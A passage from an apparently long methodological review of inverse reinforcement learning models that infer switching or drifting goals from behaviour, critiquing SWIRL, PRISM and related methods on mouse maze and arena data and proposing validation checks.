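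Only the full model, S-2, recovered the rewards accurately. Only S-1 and S-2, the two variants with state-dependent switching, reliably divided held-out trajectories into the correct modes. All four variants predicted better than a model with a single fixed reward. S-2's results stayed reasonable when Ke and colleagues scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions used for fitting.

The simulation followed the structure of S-2, so S-2 had a natural advantage. It also needed less memory than it appears to. Let $r(p,c)$ be the reward for being in cell $c$ after cell $p$. The soft Q-function is then

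$$Q\big((p,c),a\big) = r(p,c) + \gamma\sum_{n} P(n\mid c,a)\,V(c,n).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels in the Boltzmann policy. The second term does not contain $p$. The agent's choice therefore depends only on its current cell. An ordinary memoryless reward for moves, such as one that rewards entering the water but not staying there, would produce exactly the same behaviour.

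S-1 and I-1 could not express this because they gave rewards only to places, though the state-action rewards in Zhu and colleagues' original model could have. The grid results show that state-dependent switching helps when switches depend on the state. S-2's advantage over S-1 shows that rewarding moves as well as places helps, which is a weaker claim than that what the agent wants depends on its history.

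### Whole nights in the labyrinth

Ke and colleagues then cut the recordings of the ten thirsty mice in the labyrinth into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and fitted 80% of them, without first sorting them into similar runs. Earlier studies had fitted a selected set of similar runs, each about 20 steps long.

With three modes, S-2 found one reward that was high at the water port (water), one that was high at the entrance (home) and one spread over the rest of the maze (explore). The model was not given the location of the port or the entrance. Visits to the port came near the end of water segments, and visits to the entrance usually came at the end of home segments. The other three variants switched modes more rapidly and labelled as water-seeking some stretches in which the mouse never reached the port.

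The explore reward at the port depended on where the mouse had been. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving. This makes sense because the port stayed dry for a while after each drop.

Both state-dependent switching and two-state rewards improved the prediction of held-out trajectories. Ke and colleagues conclude that mice take at least two locations into account as they navigate. But their reported labyrinth rewards depend on the previous and current node, not the action, so the cancellation above applies and S-2's predicted choice within a mode depends only on the current node. S-2's gain over S-1 may come entirely from its ability to reward moves between nodes.

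Longer histories give better evidence for memory. Rewards on three or four successive nodes predicted held-out behaviour better still, although the inferred modes hardly changed. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse that does not know the whole maze relies on where it has been. Turning habits could also explain the gain. Rosenberg and colleagues had found that exploring mice avoided doubling back and alternated left and right turns. A reward on three nodes can capture the first habit, and a reward on four can capture the second. If these habits explain the gain, the extra memory describes how a mouse searches, and its goals may depend on history no more than they did in the models with shorter histories.

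### An empty arena

In a third dataset, mice wandered around an empty arena. Software had divided the video into short recurring actions called syllables, such as grooming, sniffing or running. Ke and colleagues treated the current syllable as the state and the next syllable as the action. They used 159 trajectories of 300 syllables each and compared the fitted rewards with dopamine recordings.

Here the two-state rewards made predictions worse, whether or not switching depended on the state, and S-1 predicted best. Ke and colleagues attribute this to how they prepared the data. They kept only the nine most frequent syllables and merged repeats of the same one, so a step might cover a long bout of grooming or a brief sniff. The previous state could then be from very different times in the past, which would make any effect of history hard to learn.

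They also conclude from the same result that the behaviour depends only on the current syllable. But if the preparation blurred the timing, the poor score of S-2 is not good evidence that the animals lacked a longer memory. S-2 may also have overfitted, because a reward for each pair of current and next syllables has 81 values per mode, and adding the previous syllable raises that to 729. S-1 already rewarded moves from one syllable to the next in this experiment, so S-2 could not gain the advantage it probably had in the labyrinth.

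### PRISM

A window of a few states can't record how long a mouse has gone without water. Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM (probabilistic recurrent intention switching model), replaces the window with a recurrent neural network. The network processes a trajectory one step at a time and updates a list of 128 numbers that summarises the trajectory so far. It uses this list to compute $f_t(k)$, the probability that mode $k$ is active at step $t$. Training determines what the list retains, so the researcher does not have to choose the length of the history.

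Each mode has its own reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The method combines the network's output with the policy for each mode:

$$w_t(k) = \frac{f_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the network gives the water mode a probability of 0.7 and the home mode 0.3. The mouse then makes a move that has probability 0.2 in the water mode and 0.8 in the home mode. The probability of the water mode falls to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.37.

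The re-estimation step uses these weights to maximise

$$\sum_{t,k} w_t(k)\,\log f_t(k) \;+\; \sum_k\sum_t w_t(k)\,\log \pi_k(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first sum contains only the network's parameters. The second splits into one part per reward, so each mode becomes an ordinary fixed-reward problem in which some steps count more than others. Sheng and colleagues solve each problem with the direct calculation from hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

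SWIRL's objective separates in much the same way. The main difference is that PRISM treats the modes at different steps as independent once the trajectory is given, so it needs no forward-backward pass and its work per step grows with the number of modes $K$ instead of $K^2$. With three modes, this saves very little time. In the labyrinth, computing the weights took 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round, and nearly all the rest was spent on the three rewards.

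Because of this independence, later moves don't revise PRISM's weight for a step, which uses the history and the current move. In the corridor example of the previous section, the weight for a single step right would stay the same even if later moves showed that the step had been a slip. Sheng and colleagues had to add penalties for changes in $f_t$ between neighbouring steps to prevent the modes from flickering in the labyrinth.

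Another problem is that, in the grid and labyrinth experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action the demonstrator takes at that step. The action therefore counts twice, once through $f_t$ and once through the policy. In an extreme case, one mode would always step left, another would always step right, and the network would select the mode that matched the action in its input. The model would then assign probability 1 to every action without having predicted any of them. PRISM's mode probabilities therefore describe a step that has already been recorded, and held-out scores computed from them do not purely measure how well the model forecasts actions.

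### A hidden frustration counter

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a version of Zhu and colleagues' grid with barriers. The agent either heads for the far corner or gives up and returns to its starting point. A counter goes up by one at each barrier. The chance of a switch is 0.15 times the counter, up to 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. The observer sees the agent's moves but not the counter.

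They generated 1,024 trajectories and compared PRISM with hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which has a memoryless chain, and with three methods that fit a single reward. The errors below are average absolute differences in state value, measured under the true reward, between the true policy and the fitted one:

| Method | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two modes | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
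| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two modes | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Same reward solver, one mode | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy, one mode | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy, one mode | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both policies, but their table shows this only for "abandon". For "goal", the single reward fitted with the same solver had a lower error. The agent starts every run by heading for the corner, so one reward fitted to all the data probably matches "goal" more closely than "abandon".

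PRISM outperforms the memoryless chain by 0.11 for "goal", which is within the variation between repeated fits, and by 0.52 for "abandon", which is slightly more than that variation. In the one trajectory shown in detail, PRISM's probability for "abandon" rose with the hidden counter and jumped after repeated barriers, a pattern that a memoryless chain cannot directly represent. So the network seems to help with the timing of switches, and there is some evidence that it also improves the fitted policy, but only for "abandon".

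A researcher who suspected that switching depended on the number of barriers could also add that count to the state. The chance of switching stops rising at six barriers, so seven values (zero to six) are enough, and the grid would have 175 states instead of 25. A model with state-dependent switching could then represent the agent exactly. The network is useful when the researcher doesn't know what to count.

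### What memory costs

With $L=2$, the 127 nodes of the labyrinth become $127^2 = 16{,}129$ states, a figure that Sheng and colleagues cite against SWIRL. With $L=4$, there are about 260 million. Most of these sequences cannot occur, because each node connects to at most three others. If the mouse moves to a neighbouring node at every step, only 252 pairs and 1,488 four-node paths are possible. A program that stored only those would need much less memory and computation, though the saving would be smaller in an environment with more connections. Even a four-node window would contain no information about a drink a minute earlier.

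Ke and colleagues report that a fit took 15 to 30 minutes with two-state memory and two to three hours with four-state memory, on data-centre graphics processors. PRISM took about five minutes for the labyrinth on a laptop's graphics processor. The comparison is rough because the hardware and the number of rounds differed, but PRISM's running time does not grow with the length of memory in this way.

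PRISM still needs a table of states, along with known or estimated transition probabilities between them. For video of human-operated robots, Sheng and colleagues had to sort the images into 2,048 clusters first, which loses detail. The method also needs the whole trajectory in advance, so it can't monitor a demonstrator live. The team also tried a variant with explicit switching probabilities. This variant could in principle run live and predicted about as well, but its rewards were harder to interpret.

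### One reward with memory or several without

Once rewards can depend on history, a mouse that seems to have changed its goal can also be described as having one goal with several stages. The fixed reward in the previous section, which depended on whether the mouse had drunk yet, is an example.

A reward machine is a compact way to write such a reward. It has a few nodes, and the demonstrator is at one node at a time. Events such as reaching the water move the demonstrator between nodes, and the current node and the event together determine the reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) inferred reward machines from behaviour in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. Their paper predates SWIRL, which Ke and colleagues describe as the first method to bring history-dependent rewards into inverse reinforcement learning.

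A switching model can copy any reward machine if it has one mode per node and switches modes with certainty whenever the machine would change nodes. Mode $k$ has the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s,k)$, where $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy at node $k$. By the argument of Cao and colleagues, a demonstrator with this reward has a value of zero everywhere and follows exactly that policy.

A single reward that depends on history can also copy a switching model. Take the long corridor from the previous section, where the mouse steps left with probability 0.8 in the water mode and 0.2 in the home mode, and keeps its mode with probability 0.95. After a long run of lefts, someone who sees only the moves should expect another left with probability 0.76. This falls to 0.65 after one right and 0.46 after two. A mouse with a single reward for continuing in its recent direction could have exactly these probabilities.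 For any switching model, the logarithm of the choice probabilities given the whole history is one fixed reward that reproduces the model's behaviour.

That reward may need an unlimited memory, so limits on memory can narrow the choice. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) proved that a long enough history determines a reward machine up to a class of equivalent ones, if the observer knows which events matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) dropped that condition. It calls two machines policy-equivalent if both lead to the same choice probabilities after every history, so no amount of behaviour in the same environment can distinguish them.

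Their method looks for pairs of histories after which the demonstrator behaves differently in the same cell. The machine must be at different nodes after the two histories, and a solver searches for machines that satisfy all such constraints. For $n$ cells and at most $u$ nodes, histories of length $nu^2$ are enough. A robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid has a four-node machine, which gives a bound of 256 steps, but nine steps were enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its parts. This test used the exact choice probabilities. The method also assumes that events determine every change of node, so it would not fit a mouse that sometimes loses interest for no visible reason.

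They also point out that a demonstrator may need memory to keep track of its progress through a task or of something it cannot currently see. A mouse that leaves the port after drinking might be moving on to its next goal or might remember that the port is dry.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that their switching model does not reduce to a single reward, because their driver can't plan around the switch. This suggests testing whether the demonstrator plans past its current goal. A mouse with one reward for drinking and then going home should do so. Suppose it starts in cell 5 of the short corridor, with spouts in cells 2 and 8 and home in cell 0. It should prefer the spout in cell 2, which is on the way home, and if the experimenter moves its home to cell 10, it should come to prefer the one in cell 8. In the switching models described here, the mouse plans for each goal as if it were permanent,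 so when thirsty it should treat the two spouts alike wherever its home is.

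## Choosing the number of goals and testing the result

For most of these models, the researcher must choose the number of goals. Adding goals rarely worsens the fit to the training data and can also compensate for memory the model lacks, so a good fit doesn't show that the number is right. Researchers usually check the number using the held-out log-likelihood. They fit the model to part of the data, then average the log probability it assigns to each action in the rest. Scores closer to zero are better, and an extra goal that only fits noise should not raise the score.

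### How the studies chose

| Model and data | Numbers tried | Result | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, thirsty mice in labyrinth | 1–4 | Score levelled off at 2 | 2 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, same runs | 1–4 | Score rose, but a penalised score was best at 2 | 2 |
| SWIRL, whole nights in labyrinth | 2–5 | Score levelled off after 4 | 3 |
| SWIRL, empty arena | 2–5 | Score best at about 5 | 5 |
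| PRISM, whole nights in labyrinth | 1–6 | Score rose throughout | 3 |
| PRISM, robot video | 1–6 | Score rose throughout | 4 |

The choice of two maps for dynamic inverse reinforcement learning has the best support. When Ashwood and colleagues allowed a third map, it repeated the water map and barely changed the total reward. They also simulated mice with two maps in the same labyrinth, and the score peaked at two, although two and three maps tied on their small grid. But the two maps describe about 200 similar runs, from which the clustering had removed most of the exploration. SWIRL's three modes come from whole nights of the same ten mice, so the two numbers are compatible.

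Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k\log n - 2\log L,$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of data points and $L$ the likelihood. Lower is better, so each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least half of $\log n$. The labyrinth has 127 nodes with four actions each, and the normalisation leaves three free reward numbers per node, or 381 per mode. With 160 runs of about 20 steps, a new mode would have to add roughly 0.5 to the average log-likelihood per decision. With the whole-night recordings, the same mode would need to add only about 0.02. A BIC that favours two goals may therefore mean only that the data were too few to justify a third.

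Ke and colleagues write in their main text that three modes fitted the labyrinth best, but they report in their appendix that the score levelled off only beyond four. The fourth mode mostly split exploration into two similar modes, and they kept three for simplicity. They chose five modes for the arena because the score levelled off at five, but that was the largest number they tried, so a sixth mode might have improved the score.

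PRISM's score on the labyrinth rose with each added mode, from −0.87 with one to −0.76, −0.65, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues describe a plateau from four modes onwards, though the fifth mode raised the score by 0.04. They kept three because the maze has two obvious goals, with exploration as a third, and because three allowed a comparison with SWIRL. On the robot video, the score rose from −2.52 to −0.82, and they stopped at four modes because further modes produced segments too short to name.

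Being able to name the modes is a reasonable basis for a description that people will use, but it is weak evidence of how many goals the animal has. Researchers can usually find a name for a cluster of movements, and an animal may have goals that nobody thinks to name.

A failed fit can also look like evidence for a single goal. When Sheng and colleagues replaced PRISM's recurrent network with a Transformer, the three-mode version scored −0.8707 on the labyrinth, the same as one mode. The recurrent version had benefited from three modes on the same data, so the Transformer's score shows a problem with the fit.

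### When the score includes the action

A held-out score measures forecasting only if the model commits itself before seeing the action. For a model with modes, the forecast is

$$P(a_t\mid \text{past}) = \sum_k P(z_t=k\mid \text{past})\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where the past includes the current state $s_t$ but not the action $a_t$. If the component that assigns modes has already seen $a_t$, it can pick whichever mode makes that action likely.

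In the long corridor example, the mouse steps left with probability 0.8 in the water mode and 0.2 in the home mode. An observer who doesn't know which mode is active gives a left step a probability of 0.5, which scores −0.69. An observer who sees the step first can choose the water mode for a left step and the home mode for a right step. Every step then gets a probability of 0.8 and scores −0.22, even though the observer has predicted nothing. The values for the two possible steps add up to 1.6 rather than 1, so they are not a forecast.

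More modes make the problem worse. At a junction with three exits, three modes are enough to give each exit its own mode. The score could then reach zero even for a mouse that chose exits at random, although no real forecast of its choices could average better than −1.10. Such a score can keep rising as modes are added, however many goals the mouse actually has.

PRISM's network takes the current action as input in the grid and labyrinth tests. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the test score and link to no code. The likelihood in their model weights each mode's policy by the network's output at the same step. If they computed the test score the same way, the weights used to score an action depend on that action. They could have avoided this by delaying the network's input by one step during testing, but they don't mention doing so.

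How much this raised PRISM's scores is unclear. The labyrinth fits included penalties for rapid changes of mode, which limit how freely the network can match modes to actions. The Transformer had the same input and gained nothing from it. Still, the rise from one mode to six can't be used to count goals until somebody rescores the model without the current action. (The score for one mode is safe, because the network then has nothing to choose.)

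SWIRL's published scoring method avoids this problem. Ke and colleagues compute the score from the forward pass, which computes the probability of each mode before including the new action. Each factor in the score is therefore a forecast of that action, and the product over all steps is the probability of the whole run.

Sheng and colleagues report −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL on the same labyrinth data, but that gap is not good evidence that PRISM forecasts better. The gap between SWIRL and the one-mode score of −0.87 is more informative if they scored SWIRL by the forward pass. A single reward function over state-action pairs can reproduce any policy that depends only on the current node, so a score above the one-mode score suggests that a mouse's earlier moves help predict its next one. Either several goals or one goal combined with memory would explain that.

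A researcher can make the same mistake with any switching model by scoring it with mode probabilities revised after seeing the action. To check for this, the researcher can compute the score for every action the animal could have taken at a step, repeating the mode assignment each time, and the resulting probabilities must add up to one.

Held-out data can also lose their value as a test when they are reused. Zhu and colleagues chose among ten random starts by the test score. Ashwood and colleagues chose the number of maps, the discount factor and several other settings by the score on the same 40 runs they used to compare methods. Zhu and colleagues then ran the drifting model with those settings on the same runs, so both methods in their comparison gained some advantage from data that should have been unseen.

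### Scores that cannot be ranked

Ashwood and colleagues report scores in bits per decision, using base-2 logarithms, so a score of −1 bit equals −0.69 in natural logarithms. Converting the units alone does not make the scores comparable, because the studies also divide the data differently.

In the runs that Ashwood and colleagues prepared, each step lasts one second, staying put counts as an action, and short runs end with extra time at home. SWIRL and PRISM use sequences of node visits, in which the mouse moves at every step. A mouse sitting at home is easy to predict. If a model gives each real move a probability of 0.5 and each second at home 0.99, its average log-likelihood per step is −0.69 on moves alone but −0.56 when one step in five is spent at home. Selecting similar runs makes prediction easier still.

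A fair ranking therefore needs the same runs, steps, available actions and held-out portion, as well as a sensible baseline. On the arena data, which has nine syllables, Ke and colleagues' single-reward model scored −2.206, while guessing uniformly among the nine would score −2.197, assuming natural logarithms. The single-reward model was no better than guessing, so beating it is little evidence that the mice had several goals.

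The arena test included a better comparison, with hidden Markov models that have modes but no rewards. SWIRL scored higher, and Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that learning rewards helps. However, SWIRL's best version has a reward for every pair of current and next syllables. Within each mode, it can therefore do no better than a table of choice probabilities, which is also true of hierarchical inverse Q-learning. SWIRL's higher score may come from differences in how the two methods estimate rare transitions.

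### Drift or steps

Zhu and colleagues argue that animals' goals change in steps. Their switching model predicted the behaviour of both groups of labyrinth mice better than the drifting model, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning. It also had a better BIC, so extra parameters alone did not explain the gap. Adding maps to the drifting model barely helped. On the simulated grid, they varied the smoothness setting $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 10 to let the drifting model change more abruptly, but this made little difference. They also cite earlier evidence that mice alternate between discrete strategies in perceptual tasks.

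The two models also differ in their reward solvers and in the form of the reward, which is probably why the switching model did better even on the grid with a single goal.

The models also differ in timing, since only the switching model lets each run change at its own time. Suppose that at second six, half the mice are still heading for water and half are heading home, and each steps towards its goal with probability 0.9. A policy shared by all the mice can do no better than assign probability 0.5 to each direction, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.69 per move. A model that has inferred each mouse's goal from its earlier moves averages −0.33. The gap would be the same if every mouse's reward had drifted smoothly, as long as the mice drifted at different times.

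This probably explains why $\sigma$ mattered so little. A larger $\sigma$ lets the curve bend more sharply, but all runs still share the same curve. The simulated agents switched at different times because they switched at barriers, which they reached at different times.

Both models used labyrinth runs that Ashwood and colleagues had selected for their similarity, which reduced this handicap and if anything favoured the drifting model. The handicap remained, though, because mice on similar routes can still turn round a second or two apart. The runs of mice without a water port were also more varied, because the clustering threshold was looser. For that group, extra maps did not help the drifting model at all.

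Even a single run may not show whether the reward drifted or switched. Suppose a mouse's preference for water over home, measured in log-odds, falls steadily from +4 to −4 over eight moves. Its probability of heading for water falls from 0.98 to 0.02, but most of that change, from 0.88 to 0.12, happens in the middle four moves. A reward that drifts at a constant rate can therefore produce behaviour that looks much like a switch.

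Newer work has not settled the matter. SWIRL and PRISM did not restrict the data to similar runs, but neither study fitted a drifting reward to the whole-night data. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* argues that natural behaviour changes continuously and that dividing it into segments creates artificial boundaries. Three of its four authors also worked on SWIRL. Its main examples are movements such as grooming, in which several tendencies can overlap, but a mouse's movements could blend smoothly even if its goals switched abruptly.

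A comparison would persuade me more if both models used the same form of reward and the same solver, and both allowed the timing to differ between runs. Until someone makes that comparison, the labyrinth results are better evidence that mice change course at different times than that their rewards change in steps.

### What the other checks can show

A researcher can test a method by simulating an animal with known rewards and checking whether the method recovers them. Success shows that the method works with that amount of data when its assumptions are true. The labyrinth simulation by Ashwood and colleagues is a good example because it used the real maze, 200 runs and the weights estimated from the thirsty mice. However, its simulated data still satisfied the model's assumptions. A harder test would fit a switching model to data simulated with drifting rewards, and a drifting model to data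 simulated with switching rewards, to see what results each gives when its assumptions are false.

To test how SWIRL handles noisy data, Ke and colleagues scrambled up to 50% of the states and actions used to fit it on their simulated grid. Accuracy was high when less than 10% of the data was scrambled, reasonable up to 30%, and fell beyond that. So moderate tracking errors don't necessarily ruin a fit. But the simulated agent really had two goals, so the test couldn't show whether noise makes the method find goals that don't exist.

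**Different starts, settings and solvers.** Agreement between fits from several random starts suggests that the result does not depend on the starting point, although every start can lead to the same wrong answer. The fits should agree on the mode labels as well as the scores, because two fits can score alike but place the switches differently. Ke and colleagues changed the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.7 on the arena data and got very similar results. When they replaced SWIRL's reward solver on the grid, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.74, and the main high-reward cells were still visible.

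Visits to the water port near the end of SWIRL's water segments support the label "water", but they are not fully independent evidence because they are part of the trajectories used to fit the model. Ke and colleagues also apply a loose standard in places, accepting home segments that never reach home because they may end at one of the two nodes next to it. A stricter test would count how many segments of each kind end at the expected place and compare that with randomly placed segments of the same lengths. Successful water visits would be a better marker than location. Because the port has a 90-second delay, the timing of visits shows which ones could have produced water, and the model was not given that information. If water segments end after successful visits more often than after dry ones, the modes reflect more than location.

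In the arena experiment, Ke and colleagues compared each mode's rewards with the average dopamine level recorded for the same transitions during that mode. The model did not use these recordings, so this evidence is more independent. The correlations for the five modes were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Even the highest accounts for only 23% of the variation in dopamine. If the 72 possible transitions between two different syllables out of nine were independent, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.23 about one time in twenty, so the modes with correlations of 0.04 and 0.18 show no clear relationship.

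It is also doubtful that switching helped here. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same experiment with a reward that varied randomly but did not switch between modes. Their average rewards correlated with dopamine at about 0.3, while SWIRL's five correlations average 0.27. The comparison is rough because they used ten syllables instead of nine. They also describe dopamine as a teaching signal related to reward, which is not quite a measure of what the mouse wants.

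Measuring dopamine could test switching more directly. If the fitted reward for going from grooming to sniffing is higher in one mode than in another, dopamine during that transition should also be higher in that mode. A model with a single fixed reward predicts no such difference.

### A usable order of checks

The simulations reported by Shehab and colleagues and by the teams behind dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, SWIRL and PRISM all contained a changing reward. None of them measured how often a method finds a change when there is none. That test belongs near the start:

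1. Divide the data into three portions, one for fitting, one for choosing the number of goals and other settings, and one for a single final score. Where there are enough animals, keep each animal's data within one portion. Otherwise the score may reflect habits that the model learned from the same mouse.
2. Simulate the model you intend to use, with the real maze and the same number and length of runs. Check that the fit recovers the number of goals, the rewards and the times of change. If it fails here, real data will not rescue it.
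3. Simulate one constant reward. Fit a single reward to the real data, using the same form of reward as the full model, and generate a hundred artificial data sets from it. Put each through the same selection, cutting and fitting as the real recordings, first with one goal and then with two. Any improvement from the second goal is an artefact, including improvement from a score that has seen the action. The improvement on the real data should be larger than in at least 95 of the hundred.
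4. Repeat that test with a constant reward and a simple habit, such as the labyrinth mice's tendency to alternate left and right turns. A second mode may be fitting the habit.
5. Fit the real data from many random starts. Compare the mode labels as well as the scores, and vary the discount factor and the smoothness or switching settings.
6. Compute the final score as a forecast and check that the probabilities add up to one. Compare the model with a plain table of action frequencies, a single reward that includes recent history, and both drifting and switching rewards with separate timing for each run.
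7. Compare the result with markers that the model never saw, such as successful drinks or dopamine. Write down beforehand which mode should go with which marker and how strong the relationship should be, because with five modes and several markers some pair will probably match by chance.

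## Telling changed goals from learning and changed beliefs

Even if the checks above show that neither a single reward nor a simple habit explains some behaviour, they cannot show that the goal changed. A person who acts differently may want the same thing as before but have learned a better way to get it or come to believe something new. They may also be tired or have different options. A switching model with no variables for these other causes can only fit the new behaviour by changing the reward.

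### Two shops and one wish

Suppose someone buys coffee every week and cares only about paying the lowest price. Coffee costs €4 at shop A and €3 at shop B, but the person thinks B charges €5. They buy at A for ten weeks, until a neighbour mentions the real prices, and then buy at B for the next ten.

A belief model keeps the wish fixed and lets the belief move. Let $d_t$ be how many euros cheaper the person believes B to be in week $t$, and let each euro saved be worth 2.2. The Boltzmann policy gives

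$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2.2\,d_t)}.$$

The belief $d_t$ is −1 for ten weeks and +1 afterwards, so each week the person has a probability of 0.9 of going to the shop they believe is cheaper. The twenty choices together have probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12.

A switching model gives each shop a reward and fits two modes, one in which A is worth 2.2 more than B and one in which B is worth 2.2 more than A. Given the time of the switch, it also assigns the choices a probability of 0.12. If a mode lasts from one week to the next with probability 0.95, the hindsight calculation gives the "A" mode a probability of 0.90 in week 10 and 0.10 in week 11. The model dates a real event quite accurately, but that event was a conversation about prices rather than a change in goals.

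Describing the shops by their actual prices makes the error worse. A model that assumes the person knows those prices implies that they enjoyed paying an extra euro for ten weeks and then began to dislike it.

More weeks of the same choices would not help, because the choices depend only on the product of the wish and the belief. Someone who liked high prices and held the opposite beliefs would behave identically. But the two models make different predictions about new situations. If the shops swap prices and tell everyone, the belief model predicts a return to A with probability 0.9, while the model with a reward for each shop predicts B with probability 0.9.

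Tiredness can look like a weaker preference. If a tired person picks the cheaper shop 70% of the time instead of 90%, the fitted value of a euro falls from 2.2 to 0.85, although they may care about money as much as before and just be less attentive. Missing options are easier to deal with. If shop B was closed for the first ten weeks, the researcher needs to record that in the state.

### Learners who keep improving

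Several methods assume that the reward is fixed and that the demonstrator is getting better at pursuing it. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Frenchman watching a Japanese friend learn a board game. Neither knows the rules at first, and he cannot understand the explanations. Her early mistakes help him because he can infer which moves the game penalizes from what she stops doing.

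Their learner moves from an old policy $\pi_1$ to a new one $\pi_2$ by favouring the actions that would have been best if it had otherwise kept to the old policy:

$$\pi_2(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q_{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how random the choices remain. The new policy therefore reveals the old policy's action values, up to a constant in each state. Subtracting the future part of those values gives a reward that explains the update:

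$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi_2(a\mid s) + \alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'\mid s')\log\frac{\pi_1(a'\mid s')}{\pi_2(a'\mid s')}\Big].$$

An observer who knows the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ can recover the reward, up to potential shaping, from two successive policies. In a small grid, the learner's second policy scored 0.72, while an agent trained on the reward recovered from the learner's two policies reached the best possible score, 5.68.

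When the observer had 1,000 recorded moves per update instead of exact policies, it outscored three of four kinds of learner. It scored slightly below the fourth, which used Q-learning (3.65 against 3.99, a difference within the variation between runs). Only one of the four learners updated its policy as the method assumes, so the method tolerates some error in its assumption about how the demonstrator learns.

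If the demonstrator's reward is fixed, the same reward must explain every update in a sequence, apart from the shaping terms. Jacq and colleagues use this to combine the updates into one estimate of the reward. It could also serve as a test for changing goals. If the early and late updates imply rewards that differ by more than shaping, either the goal changed or the demonstrator does not learn in the assumed way.

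People also get worse at times while they learn. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore drop the assumption of steady improvement. Their learner has policy parameters $\theta_t$ and a reward that weights known features by $\omega$. It takes steps in the direction that most increases its expected reward:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t\, J_t\,\omega.$$

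Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and $J_t$ describes how a small change in each policy parameter would change the expected total of each feature. The observer estimates the policies from the recorded actions, then alternates between fitting the learning rates and fitting $\omega$ by least squares. A learner who has reached the best policy stops changing it, so this method cannot estimate $\omega$ from their behaviour after that point.

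In a grid with five kinds of region, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the reward weights for all four types of learner they tried, including three that did not follow the gradient. A single learning step was enough when the estimate of $J_t$ was accurate. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner.

That result suggests that an observer could track a learner whose goal also changes by estimating a separate $\omega_t$ for every step. But each step depends only on the product of $\alpha_t$ and $\omega_t$, so someone who learns faster looks the same as someone who cares more. The relative weights, such as water against home, could still be estimated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate, which would determine the scale of $\omega_t$, but nobody knows a person's learning rate in advance. The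 tests by Jacq and colleagues and by Ramponi and colleagues also used only computer programs as learners.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone rearranging a desk may not know which layout they prefer until they have tried a few. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* as a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The person asks for an option, a robot decides which option to carry out, and only the person experiences the reward.

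If the person knows what they like and makes occasional mistakes, the robot can simply choose whatever they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's total expected loss then stays finite, however long the process runs. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose the old layout is known to be fairly comfortable, while the new one is better on average but goes badly on the first morning. A person who always picks the option with the best record so far goes back to the old layout, the robot does the same, and neither tries the new one again. After a thousand mornings, an observer who treats the requests as noisy signs of a settled preference will be almost certain, wrongly, that the old layout suits the person better.

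A learner's early mistake determines what they experience next, so it can keep repeating, whereas mistakes caused by ordinary noise average out. Chan and colleagues show that a robot can prevent this repetition by occasionally trying every option, with decreasing frequency, as long as the person most often asks for the option with the best average reward so far.

People's choices can reveal what rewards they received even when they choose badly. If rewards are 0 or 1, a person might repeat a choice after a success and switch after a failure, much as the mice with two water spouts did in their exploitation mode. Someone following this rule never settles on the best option, but each choice reveals whether the previous one succeeded. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot watching such a person can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

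### Doctors whose priorities moved

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, applied a belief model to real, changing decisions about which patient should receive a donor liver. They sampled 2,500 of these decisions from American transplant records covering 1995 to 2020. For each one, they compared the patient who received the liver with two others on the waiting list, using eight features such as age and blood test results.

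The model scores each patient by a weighted sum of the features and applies the Boltzmann rule to the scores. Hüyük and colleagues interpret the weights as the doctors' beliefs about which features make a transplant worthwhile. One version updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, using outcomes that the observer has to infer. The other version, which they applied to the real records, assumes only that the weights follow a random walk.

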